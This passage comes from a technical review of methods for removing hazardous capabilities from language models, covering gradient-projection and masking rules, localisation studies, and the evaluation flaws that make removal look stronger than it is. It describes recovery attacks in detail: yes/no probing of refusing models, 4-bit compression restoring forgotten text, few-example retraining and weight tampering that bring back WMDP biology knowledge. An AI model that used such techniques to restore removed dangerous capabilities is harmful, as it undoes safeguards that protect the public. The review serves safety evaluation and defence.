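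In a test on BBC news articles, NGDiff reduced Llama-2-7B's score for reciting the articles from 0.56 to 0.04 and its score for answering questions about them from 0.76 to 0.46. As with NPO, the model kept much of its knowledge of the articles even after it could no longer recite most of the text. None of these tests involved hazardous knowledge.

### Projecting the unlearning gradient

Projection comes from PCGrad, a 2020 technique for training one model on several tasks. When $u \cdot r$ is negative, the developer replaces $u$ with

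$$\tilde u = u - \frac{u \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

and adds the retain gradient as usual. Of all directions that leave the retain loss unchanged to first order, $\tilde u$ gives the most forgetting for a step of a given length. Xiao and colleagues apply the rule separately to each module of the network, so that a conflict in one place doesn't alter the update everywhere else.

They compare it with their own rule, SAGO, which uses $u$ where $u$ and $r$ have the same sign and $r$ where the signs differ. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology, then on MMLU. Before the edit, these were 64.4% and 59.8%.

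| Forget loss | Plain sum | Projection | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.7%, 25.1% | 24.5%, 53.0% | 26.0%, 54.1% |
| NPO | 30.5%, 38.2% | 32.9%, 55.4% | 30.0%, 56.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1%, 26.7% | 28.7%, 56.4% | 28.2%, 57.4% |

Both corrections preserve far more of the MMLU score than changing the forget loss does. They make even gradient ascent, the crudest loss, usable. The size of the gain is less certain, because the uncorrected versions did unusually badly in these experiments. Fan and colleagues' SimNPO model scored 48% on MMLU at a similar biology score. SAGO's advantage over that model is about 9 points, compared with 31 over the uncorrected version in these experiments.

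Xiao and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the gradients matters, rather than the balance between the losses. Their own results only partly support this, because most of the benefit came from rebalancing the losses at every step. Projection over the whole network at once gives $u + \lambda r$ with $\lambda = 1 - u \cdot r/\|r\|^2$, as Bu and colleagues had pointed out in equivalent form. This is a weighted sum whose weight changes at every step and is 1.46 in the three-weight example. With gradient ascent, this version alone raised MMLU from 25.1% to 51.0%. Projecting module by module added 2 points, and the sign rule added about 1 more.

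Conflict with the retain gradient doesn't account for all the damage. In the cyber experiment, the plain sum had an average cosine of +0.42 with the retain gradient, so a typical step should have lowered the loss on Wikipedia text, but MMLU still fell by 4 points. The retain gradient protects performance on the text used to compute it, but not necessarily on MMLU's exam questions, which cover 57 subjects.

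SAGO's guarantee also covers only retention. In the three-weight example, its direction is $(-0.5, -0.4, 0.2)$, which lowers the retain loss by $0.39h$ but raises the unlearning loss by $0.10h$. A developer who weights the two parts equally could take such a step and undo some of the forgetting.

### Disruption masking

Sondej and colleagues use the plainer sign rule from the first table, which they call disruption masking. Each weight takes its unlearning update only if the retain gradient has the same sign. They argue that damage is hard to repair because pretraining has left the weights close to the best values for general text, so a method should avoid causing damage instead of relying on the retain term to reverse it.

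Projection leaves the retain loss unchanged only because increases from some weights cancel decreases from others. In the example, the change to the first weight still raises the retain loss by $0.19h$, and the changes to the other two bring it back down. If the measured retain gradient is slightly wrong, as any estimate from one batch will be, the cancellation is no longer exact. The sign rule only requires the sign of each coordinate to be right. Sondej and colleagues make the signs more reliable by taking them from a running average of retain gradients over many batches. Averaging the unlearning gradients in the same way did not help, so the method needs a precise estimate of which weights support general performance but only a rough estimate of which ones support the capability.

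The full method, MUDMAN, combines the mask with gradient rescaling and meta-learning. It rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length, because the gradient shrinks late in training. The meta-learning part computes this gradient on a copy of the model that has relearned the forget set. MUDMAN changes only the first layer of the blocks that process each token separately. Changing other parts of the network, such as the last layer of those blocks, harmed general performance more and produced less forgetting.

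The experiments used models with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters. One task was to remove the model's ability to write Python while keeping its performance on Wikipedia text, and the other was to remove its knowledge of molecular biology. The researchers rejected any run in which loss on the retain set rose by more than 0.05 or, in the WMDP tests, MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1 point. They then fine-tuned each edited model on the forget set and measured how much of the ability came back. They did hundreds of such runs for each method to find its best settings.

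MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method built to resist relearning, in every case, by a reported 40% overall. Disruption masking accounted for most of the improvement. On Python, leaving out meta-learning or rescaling sometimes made no significant difference, while on WMDP biology all three parts helped. In a separate comparison on the smallest model, rescaling raised the forget loss after relearning from 4.80 to 8.51. An attempt to remove a tendency towards cruelty, using questions about animal abuse, only partly succeeded. Masking helped a little, and meta-learning did not help.

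One of the rejected variants helps explain why such a simple rule works. It ranked the weights by how much an update would disrupt general performance and changed only the least disruptive share of them. When the researchers tuned that share, the best value was around 50%. The simple rule changes about the same number of weights, because the two signs agree about half the time.

The comparison didn't test TAR as its designers intended, because the researchers removed its opening stage to make the two methods comparable. A model that had undergone no unlearning scored only 43.5% on WMDP biology after the same fine-tuning, less than 20 points above chance. The researchers also excluded all biology and health questions from their MMLU check. That is reasonable if the goal is to forget biology, but it means the 1-point limit doesn't cover medicine.

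### Does it help to find the capability first?

The sign rule chooses weights again at each step. A developer could instead try to find where the model keeps a capability and change only that part. Gandikota and colleagues' method, ELM, did much more damage when it could change more weights. This supports changing few weights, but localisation is worth the work only if the weights it finds are better than an equally small set picked at random.

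*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) presents a localisation method called LOCUS. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, of similar length and structure. The researchers run the model on both questions and swap activations between the runs, one part of the network at a time. If putting the harmless activation into the hazardous run lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, that part is necessary for the capability. If the reverse swap raises that confidence, the part helps to produce the capability. The part's score is the sum of the two effects. LOCUS keeps the top 20% of layers, then the top 20% of the blocks within them, then the top 20% of the weight matrices within those blocks. It then marks 1% of the weights in those matrices as editable, those with the largest product of weight and gradient.

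The second stage looks for the directions that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones. For each pair, LOCUS subtracts the harmless activation from the hazardous one, then finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. It does the same for ordinary text and removes the overlap. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions that remain, each selected matrix $W$ becomes

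$$W\,(I - \lambda QQ^{\top}),$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the edit. At $\lambda = 1$ the matrix no longer responds to anything along those directions. Eight directions were nearly enough. Going from one to eight lowered WMDP accuracy from 52.4% to 41.0%, and going to sixteen lowered it by less than 1 point more.

In its last stage, LOCUS uses 100 steps of gradient training to suppress what remains of the unwanted capability. It projects each forgetting gradient away from the gradients of 16 batches of ordinary text, then applies the result only to the editable weights. Leaving out the other weights after projecting partly undoes the projection, because they may have helped cancel the overlap with the ordinary-text gradients. Das and Roy measured the remaining alignment with those gradients as small, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

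On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, LOCUS lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on five general tests. Gradient ascent over the whole network lowered the WMDP score to 39.8% and kept a reported 87.4% of general performance. The 87.4% figure may be too high, because applying the paper's formula to the separate test scores gives an average of about 79%. The same calculation for LOCUS matches the reported 95.8%.

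The edited model scored 38.9%, which is 13.9 points above chance. It was 37.1 points above chance before the edit, so it kept more than a third of the measured knowledge. LOCUS also had an easier task than RMU, because it was trained on WMDP's own questions and tested on a held-out fifth of them, whereas Li and colleagues trained on scientific papers. A model edited to forget biology fell from 64.8% to 37.8% on that subject but lost less than 1 point on the cyber and chemistry questions, so LOCUS did not simply break the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

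To test whether localisation helped, Das and Roy also edited the same number of randomly chosen modules. When they edited few modules, editing the selected ones generally lowered WMDP accuracy much more than editing random ones. This advantage shrank as the number of modules grew.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, had reached a much less favourable result. Using TOFU and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they tested three existing localisation methods on value vectors, the lists of numbers that the token-by-token blocks add to a model's activations. They used each method to select the 10% of vectors most relevant to the forget set, then trained only those with NPO. On both models, training a random 10% gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention.

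That could mean that the three methods identified the wrong location. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues trained a model on the retained authors, then taught it the remaining authors while allowing only a random 10% of the value vectors to change, so they knew where the new knowledge was stored. They then ran unlearning on either those vectors or a different random 10%, using four unlearning methods and five random seeds. Targeting the true location had no significant advantage in any comparison, with every p-value above 0.3. Five seeds could be too few to detect a small benefit, but some differences favored the true location and others favored the random one.

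An output-based loss only requires the model's answers to change, and many different sets of weights can produce that change. Training may therefore block the model from using the material it was trained to forget without removing that material from the weights. A test that only checks answers would not detect what remains.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) examined this second possibility in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then checked which weights each unlearning method changed. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the true location shows more sign of editing than one from outside it, so a score of 0.5 means the method targets the location no better than chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest among the existing methods, at 0.515.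 Gradient ascent with a retain term scored 0.915 when restricted to the true location.

The restricted version forgot more. It reproduced 1.6% of the tokens in the forgotten addresses, against 17.7% for SimNPO, and both kept the retained details perfectly. It also leaked the fewest addresses when the researchers fine-tuned each model on other people's details and then questioned the model repeatedly. SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone and driving licence numbers. The two methods use different losses and change different weights, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the advantage came from the choice of weights.

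The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues allowed changes to a tenth of the value vectors, and Das and Roy found that location matters less as the edit gets larger. Boglioni and colleagues saw the clearest benefit from localisation after an attack, but Lee's main comparison didn't include an attack. Localisation therefore seems most useful for very small edits, and perhaps for edits that need to last. There is little evidence that localising a larger edit spares other capabilities.

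The right location to edit also depends on the purpose. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers where a model looks up a fact from the later parts that read it out. It favours editing the lookup layers, on the hypothesis that an attacker could find another way to read out a fact that is still present in the activations. A developer who chooses the location by tracing which parts affect the answer may edit the readout instead.

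### Knowledge with two uses

Every method in this section depends on some difference between the forget and retain gradients. Consider a fact about how a virus enters human cells, which a vaccine developer and a weapon-maker both need. If the same passage is in both the forget and retain sets, gradient ascent gives $u = -r$ exactly. Projection then reduces $u$ to zero, disruption masking blocks every update because no signs agree, and NGDiff's two unit vectors cancel. Localisation can't help either, because the two gradients are opposed in every weight. Whichever weights it selects, a small step that makes the passage less likely for the weapon-maker also makes it less likely for the vaccine developer.

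Most cases are less extreme, but the overlap can be large even between unrelated facts. Boglioni and colleagues found in early trials that some methods unlearned poorly when the forget and retain sets held the same type of detail, such as different people's email addresses, so they always paired different types. The overlap is harder to avoid for real people. When Xiao and colleagues made Llama-3-8B forget 50 celebrities, SAGO with SimNPO had the best retention of any method they tried. Even so, the score on closely related subjects, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 85.1 to 56.9, while the score on the celebrities fell from 83.2 to 12.9.

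*FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how unlearning can fail by leaving related facts that should be removed or by erasing ones that should be kept. In a dual-use field, the same fact can belong to both groups. For example, knowledge of how a virus spreads between animals is ordinary veterinary science, but it may also help someone fill in a missing step.

A developer can remove the conflict by leaving legitimate virology out of the retain set, as Li and colleagues did when they used Wikipedia articles for RMU. LOCUS also leaves it out when measuring overlap. Das and Roy found that the directions for hazardous knowledge shared between 19% and 32% of their geometry with those for general benign text, but a comparison with legitimate virology could give a much higher figure. The choice of retain set therefore determines how much virology the model keeps, and a better optimiser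 only makes the result match that choice more closely.

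## How test scores can overstate removal

Most of the results so far are based on how far a model's score fell on the forgotten subject and how little it fell on a general test such as MMLU. Both scores depend on how the tester asked the questions, when training stopped and which copy of the weights was tested. A model can therefore score poorly on the subject, keep most of its general score, and still have much of the capability.

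In November 2026, Proud and Fram examined these problems for the AI company Reflection in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They tried to remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities from public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. The stand-ins were facts about geography and films, and the ability to program in Perl. They wanted an edit that a company could apply after finding a dangerous capability in a finished model, and that would keep the capability from returning once the weights were public, but no method they tried achieved this.

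### What a sound test must show

For original weights $\theta_0$ and edited weights $\theta$, Proud and Fram require that

$$\Delta U(\theta;\theta_0)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a,\,f}\; M_f\bigl(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\bigr)\le\tau$$

$\Delta U$ is the collateral damage, and $M_f$ is the score on the target capability when questions are in format $f$, such as multiple choice or open-ended. The attack $a$ changes the weights within a fixed budget, and "cast" rounds them to the numerical precision used to run the model. The developer chooses the limits $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$. The Perl experiments allowed the share of problems solved to fall by less than 0.10 in each of Python and Bash, and the loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05.

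Using a model's maximum score across formats is a much stricter test than using its average. Suppose guessing scores 25% in each of five formats, and a model scores 25% in four of them and 90% in the fifth. Its average is 38%, which looks like nearly complete removal, but anyone who wants the knowledge can still get it through the fifth format.

### Recognising an answer the model doesn't give

Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about geography. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" A much smaller model then proposed answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and the researchers asked the refusing models whether each one was correct, yes or no. They counted the candidate with the highest odds of "Yes" against "No" as the model's answer. When the list contained the right answer, the refusing models picked it 90.8%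 of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

This is good evidence that the models retained the facts, although the researchers had looked at some of those facts while designing the test. It doesn't show that an attacker would gain anything from the method. Over all 159 questions, including those where the list lacked the right answer, the method was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the small model's own majority answer. Capital cities are too easy a subject to measure that gain.

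Refusal training isn't meant to erase facts, so the results for RMU, which disrupts a model's activations, matter more. Proud and Fram made 24 RMU edits to two Qwen3 models at three depths. In the deepest edits, accuracy fell to between 0.47 and 0.60 when the researchers ranked possible completions by probability. When they instead asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate and ranked the candidates by the probability of "Yes", the edited models chose the right answer every time in all eight runs. A yes-or-no question supplies the answer, so the model only has to recognise it. All 24 edits also exceeded the limits on collateral damage, meaning that the models lost too much of what they were supposed to keep.

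Scores can also overstate removal when they are measured only on the questions in the forget set, because the model may still answer other questions about the same claims. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote questions in four formats about claims from scientific papers and divided the questions on each claim between two sets. They trained OLMo-3-7B against the first set, using gradient ascent with a retain term. On computer science claims, the rate of exact answers fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the first set, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the second. In one clear exception, NPO made Llama-3-8B forget medical claims in both sets, but the model's MMLU score also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%.

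Indirect questions can also recover facts that direct ones don't. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B lost 58.9% of its earlier accuracy on direct questions after NPO, but only 15.9% on questions it could answer by ruling out alternatives. The hardest format to suppress varied by method, so a tester can't choose one difficult format in advance and skip the others. After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B lost 22.0% on direct questions, 87.9% on questions that combined two conditions, and 10.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

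Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is an easy extra check on whether a model has forgotten the answer. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) applied it to models that read both images and text. On one set of science questions, the unlearned models gave the correct answer in all the other orders tested for 25% of the questions they seemed to have forgotten, compared with 6% for a model retrained without the material. On a second benchmark the figures were 9% and 7%, so the problem doesn't always appear.

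### Knowing when to stop

Training has to continue until the capability is gone but stop before other abilities are lost. To test how far apart these two points are, Proud and Fram removed Perl from Qwen3-8B. They gave the model four attempts at each of 33 problems and ran its programs against tests.

The original model's success rate was 0.939. When RMU edited all 36 layers at once, the rate declined slowly at first and was still 0.455 at step 367, but it fell to 0.114 by step 373. The share of original performance lost rose from 52% to 88% in those six steps. A developer who checked the model every 50 steps would probably miss the whole fall. This was a single run, but representation noising, which pushes activations towards random noise, was more abrupt in all eight of its runs. At step 27 or 28, the share lost jumped in one step from between 55% and 64% to between 76% and 93%. Later in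 training, the success rate on Bash problems had fallen by more than 0.20, twice the limit.

Running code after every training step is slow, so a developer might instead track the probability that the model assigns to correct programs. This probability was a poor guide to how well the model could still program. When it crossed a fixed threshold, representation noising had destroyed at least 76% of Perl performance, while NPO had destroyed 8% to 15%.

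Performance declined more smoothly with edits to a single layer. Proud and Fram defined a clean stop as a point where the model had lost at least 56% of its Perl performance and passed every check on damage and output. All five single-layer runs had such a point, compared with at most two runs in five for edits to 3, 9, 18 or 36 layers. The comparison makes the single-layer edits look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers picked the stopping points afterwards from saved copies. The edits also differed in position and strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

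The cleanly stopped edits were easy to undo. All five single-layer models regained at least half of their lost performance after training on eight examples. The researchers also tried stopping edits to all layers during training, using a rule fixed beforehand. Three of five runs damaged Bash before they reached the Perl target, as did all five runs in a separate group whose retain set included Bash.

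Film facts were easier to remove cleanly than Perl. For film facts, every choice of layers produced a clean stop in at least two of five runs. That fits the earlier evidence that specialised facts are easier than skills to separate from a model's other knowledge.

Failed programs were still recognisable as Perl after a single-layer edit, but in the pilot runs that edited 3 spread-out layers or all 36, the replies became truncated or empty. An empty reply scores zero even if the model can still write the program, so a tester needs to read the failures as well as count them.

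### Changes that disappear in rounding

Training often stores each weight as a 32-bit number, but companies commonly release and run models in bf16, a 16-bit format with much coarser steps. Between 1/128 and 1/64 (about 0.0078 and 0.0156), bf16 values are $2^{-14}$, or about 0.000061, apart. For example, the closest bf16 values to 0.012329 are 0.012268 and 0.012390. If training moves a weight from 0.012329 by less than half a step, about 0.00003, rounding to bf16 erases the change.

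Proud and Fram give the example of ten training steps with Adam, a version of gradient descent that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step.

| Learning rate | Change after ten steps | Weight in training | Weight in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.012339 | 0.012329 (unchanged) |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.012429 | 0.012451 |

Rounding to bf16 erases changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. Unlearning is especially vulnerable because developers keep the learning rate low to protect other abilities, which makes the weight changes small. In early Perl runs with gradient ascent and SimNPO, the probability of correct programs fell 2.3 to 7.2 times as much in the models during training as in the saved bf16 copies. A follow-up with four methods was inconclusive.

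Rounding can also hide recovery. The researchers took a model edited to remove its Perl ability and retrained it on eight examples. At the lower learning rate, rounding the model to bf16, a 16-bit format, erased 82% of the regained performance. At higher rates, nearly all of it survived in the runs with measurable recovery. Rounding therefore doesn't protect the edit, since an attacker can use a higher rate. But a tester who tries only a low rate and measures the result in bf16 could wrongly conclude that the edit resists relearning.

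The loss can be extreme in models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and +1. In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned one such model, Falcon-E-1B, on school mathematics. Exporting it with its maker's tool cut its score from 58.8% to 0.8%. When the testers accepted the last number in each reply, the exported model still scored 47.1%, so much of the drop came from a change in how it wrote its answers. After fine-tuning at a much higher learning rate, the export made no detectable difference. They weren't studying unlearning, but their result shows how much a released model can differ from the one that was tested.

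People who run public models on their own computers often compress the weights further, to 8 or 4 bits. This is called quantisation. In a common scheme with $N$ bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to a limited set of values, which can erase the small changes made by unlearning. If the largest weight in a block is 0.2, these values are 0.0016 apart with 8 bits and 0.025 apart with 4, so 4-bit rounding erases far more of the changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter books. With methods that protected other abilities, models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before compression and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits changed little.

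In one case, gradient ascent with a KL retain term lowered a model's score for reciting the books it was meant to forget from 99.8 to 13.0. After 4-bit compression, the score rose to 75.6, close to the 85.3 of the original model compressed the same way. A model trained by gradient ascent without a retain term scored zero both before and after compression, but it could no longer answer the retain questions either.

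Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed larger steps, restricted to the modules where the forget loss has the largest gradients. With NPO and a retain term, this lowered the compressed model's recitation score from 66.0 to zero, but its score on material it should retain also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. Forgetting seems to survive compression better with two newer methods. With *KUDA* (2026), it largely survived both levels of compression, though general performance fell somewhat at 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the recitation score for news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8. Quantisation doesn't undo every edit, but a test at full precision can't show which edits will survive.

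### Localisation and the study's conclusion

Proud and Fram also tried four ways of finding which weights to edit, and none clearly beat an untargeted edit or a random one.

The first method split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into components and looked for those whose removal would suppress a single fact. It failed even on the 34 facts used to fit it, because weak edits left the fact in place and strong ones damaged related facts or performance on general text. The second, applied to film facts in Qwen3-1.7B, lowered accuracy from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it began to damage neighbouring facts. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy by about 0.70, but the researchers didn't check its side effects when accuracy fell that far.

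The third method, PISCES, edits internal features that the researchers associate with a concept. Its edits resisted recovery better than RMU's, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features. Without that comparison to random edits, PISCES would have looked like a success. The fourth method reset the input vectors of tokens that name particular entities, which cut recall of the facts to 0.06. It works only when a name has its own token, and only 1 of the 307 tokens checked in Qwen3's vocabulary qualified.

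Proud and Fram conclude that post-hoc unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A safety case is a documented argument that a release is safe. They acknowledge that they tested stand-ins for weapons-related work on fairly small models, not the real work on the largest models, and that several results come from exploratory runs. They also acknowledge that when they failed to recover a capability, attacks they didn't try might have succeeded.

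The stand-ins could mislead in either direction. Perl and Bash are similar, so removing one without the other may be harder than removing specialised biology. A dangerous project also involves many connected steps, and testing single facts or short programs can't show whether an edit would disrupt them. The negative conclusion is convincing for the methods and models tested, and the burden of proof is now on anyone who claims that the same methods work at a larger scale.

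### Forget and retain questions asked apart

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. A method can do well on such a test merely by telling the two kinds of question apart. To demonstrate this, Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The filter searches each question and answer for the names of the authors to be forgotten and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It scored at least 99.7% on forgetting and 100% on retention without changing any of the model's weights.

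A follow-up test combined questions about two invented authors in one prompt, one the model was supposed to forget and one it was supposed to remember. A model retrained without data on the first author made up an answer about him and answered correctly about the second. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" replies refused both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions, let both through, and the model gave the name it was supposed to have forgotten.

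Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a larger test of this kind, *BLUR*. They tested models made to forget Harry Potter or real celebrities. When each retain question was paired with a forget question, these models' answers to the retain questions overlapped two to three times less with the original model's answers. Some of that drop may come from asking two questions at once, but they don't report the same comparison for the original model.

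They also put terms from the hazardous texts among the wrong answers to MMLU questions. RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent's rose slightly, from 57.8% to 58.5%. The researchers suggest that gradient ascent had made those terms improbable, which made the wrong answers easier to reject. However, Huu-Tien and colleagues found in the similar test described earlier that methods that act on output probabilities were more fragile than RMU. The side effect therefore seems to depend on the details of training as well as the type of method.

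Benchmarks also tend to leave out dual-use questions, which belong in neither set. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox, a toxin that could also serve as a weapon, is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Developers most need to decide how the edited model should handle questions like these.

### One answer or many

Benchmarks usually score one answer per question, produced by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Deployed models often sample tokens at random instead, and a user can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$. For a score that counts each answer as leaking or not, a tester can generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ that leak, and estimate

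$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that none of the $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ leaks. If 10 of 200 answers leak, leak@1 is 0.05 and leak@32 is 0.83.

The table gives their results on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over the questions about the authors to forget.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
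| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

NPO's score of 0.745 overstates the leak, because even the retrained model, whose hits can only be lucky guesses or scoring errors, reaches 0.622 without any training on the authors. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the original and retrained models that NPO closes, which is 69% with one answer and 53% with 128. Repeated sampling does therefore reveal knowledge that a single answer misses. Adding the entropy-lowering term described earlier gave a slightly worse result than plain NPO, 0.764 with 128 answers.

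RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples answers from the model during training and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. The resulting model leaks far less than the retrained model, which is useful if the aim is to keep the information from users. But a model that hardly ever guesses right behaves differently from one that never had the information.

Sampling settings can also hide a leak. Many systems choose each token from only the most probable ones, taking just enough for their probabilities to add up to a limit called top-p. At a limit of 0.2, often only one token qualifies. Sampling more answers hardly increased leakage on TOFU at that setting, but increased it steeply when there was no limit.

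A low leak rate can also mean the model is broken. On the biology part of WMDP, the accuracy of the model trained with NPO stayed at 26% no matter how many answers the testers sampled. When they asked for free text, the model wrote gibberish.

### What a report of successful removal should contain

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude from a survey of the field that the main benchmarks measure suppression well but can't certify removal against determined attempts at recovery. A developer who claims removal should report:

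- who the edit is meant to stop, including whether they have the weights and how many questions they can ask;
- the target score in each question format, with the highest one stated, and at least one format that nobody used while developing the edit;
- the same scores in the precision of the released model and, for public weights, after 4-bit compression;
- the leak rate over many sampled answers, with the sampling settings and the rate for a model that never learned the material;
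- losses on the closest legitimate skills and on prompts that mix forbidden and permitted subjects;
- the stopping rule, fixed in advance, and how many runs met it out of how many tried;
- for a localised edit, the result of editing an equally large random part of the model;
- how much of the capability returns after retraining on a stated number of examples.

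## Why removed capabilities return

A developer can check how much of a removed capability remains in an edited model's weights by training the model again and seeing how quickly the capability returns. A quick return suggests that the weights still held most of it. Proud and Fram used eight examples to half undo single-layer edits meant to remove Perl skill, so those edits had evidently left much of the skill in place.

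### The relearning test

Early versions of the retraining test counted the training steps needed to restore accuracy on the forget set. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that this count has no reliable baseline, so nobody can say how few steps would prove that the knowledge had survived. Retraining on the tested facts also teaches the model the answers.

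In one test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, the developer unlearns a set of facts and the tester then splits the set at random into two parts, T and V. The tester retrains the model on T only and asks it about V. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing T doesn't help anyone guess V. For example, knowing the year in which Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help anyone guess the year in which Pac-Man came out. If training on the first fact brings back the second, the second must have been in the weights all along. The test relies on unlearning having hidden both facts in a similar way, so that training that uncovers one also uncovers the other.

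Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean for the information to be gone. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $\theta$ stands for the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

$$I\bigl(U(\theta);\,Y\bigr) = 0$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition means that, apart from the randomness of training, the edited weights would be the same if the true answer had been 1949. Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real model, but accuracy on V gives partial evidence. High accuracy shows that the weights hold the answers, while low accuracy may only mean that this round of training failed to recover them.

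### Deeb and Roger's results

Deeb and Roger used four datasets. The first had questions about the years of major 20th-century events. The second came from MMLU, which they sorted into ten categories with little overlap, five to forget and five to keep. The third was the 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cyber questions left after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The fourth paired random names with random birth years, which the model learned through fine-tuning. For each dataset, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on another 157.

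One study applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Its main results include only edits that lowered retain accuracy by at most 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. On the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. Correct guesses inflate this figure a little, but most of the knowledge was still in the unlearned models. For example, if the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 82% of the original's accuracy above chance.

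Unlearning more aggressively made little difference. When RMU was applied to the dates of events so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, retraining still restored high accuracy on the unlearned dates. The need to protect other abilities therefore doesn't explain why the facts survived.

For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. A Llama model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed most of what fine-tuning had taught. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach facts this way, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more durable than it is. The result also depended on a small detail of the data, since retraining did recover the birthdays with an earlier version of the dataset that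 had a few duplicate names.

A model might also hide each fact separately, in which case uncovering T would not uncover V. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half intact. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set, which forced the model to hide some birthdays and not others. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They still expect the test to miss facts that a model hides in different places, such as different layers. The test also can't assess a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

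### Tampering with eight unlearning methods

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to bring the knowledge back with specially designed prompts and with tampering, which means changing the model's weights or activations. The table covers six of the methods, and its last three columns give accuracy on the biology part of WMDP.

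| Method | Conversation score (out of 10) | After unlearning | After the best prompts | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 1.3 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 6.8 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation noising | 7.1 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 7.6 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 7.6 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 1.2 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

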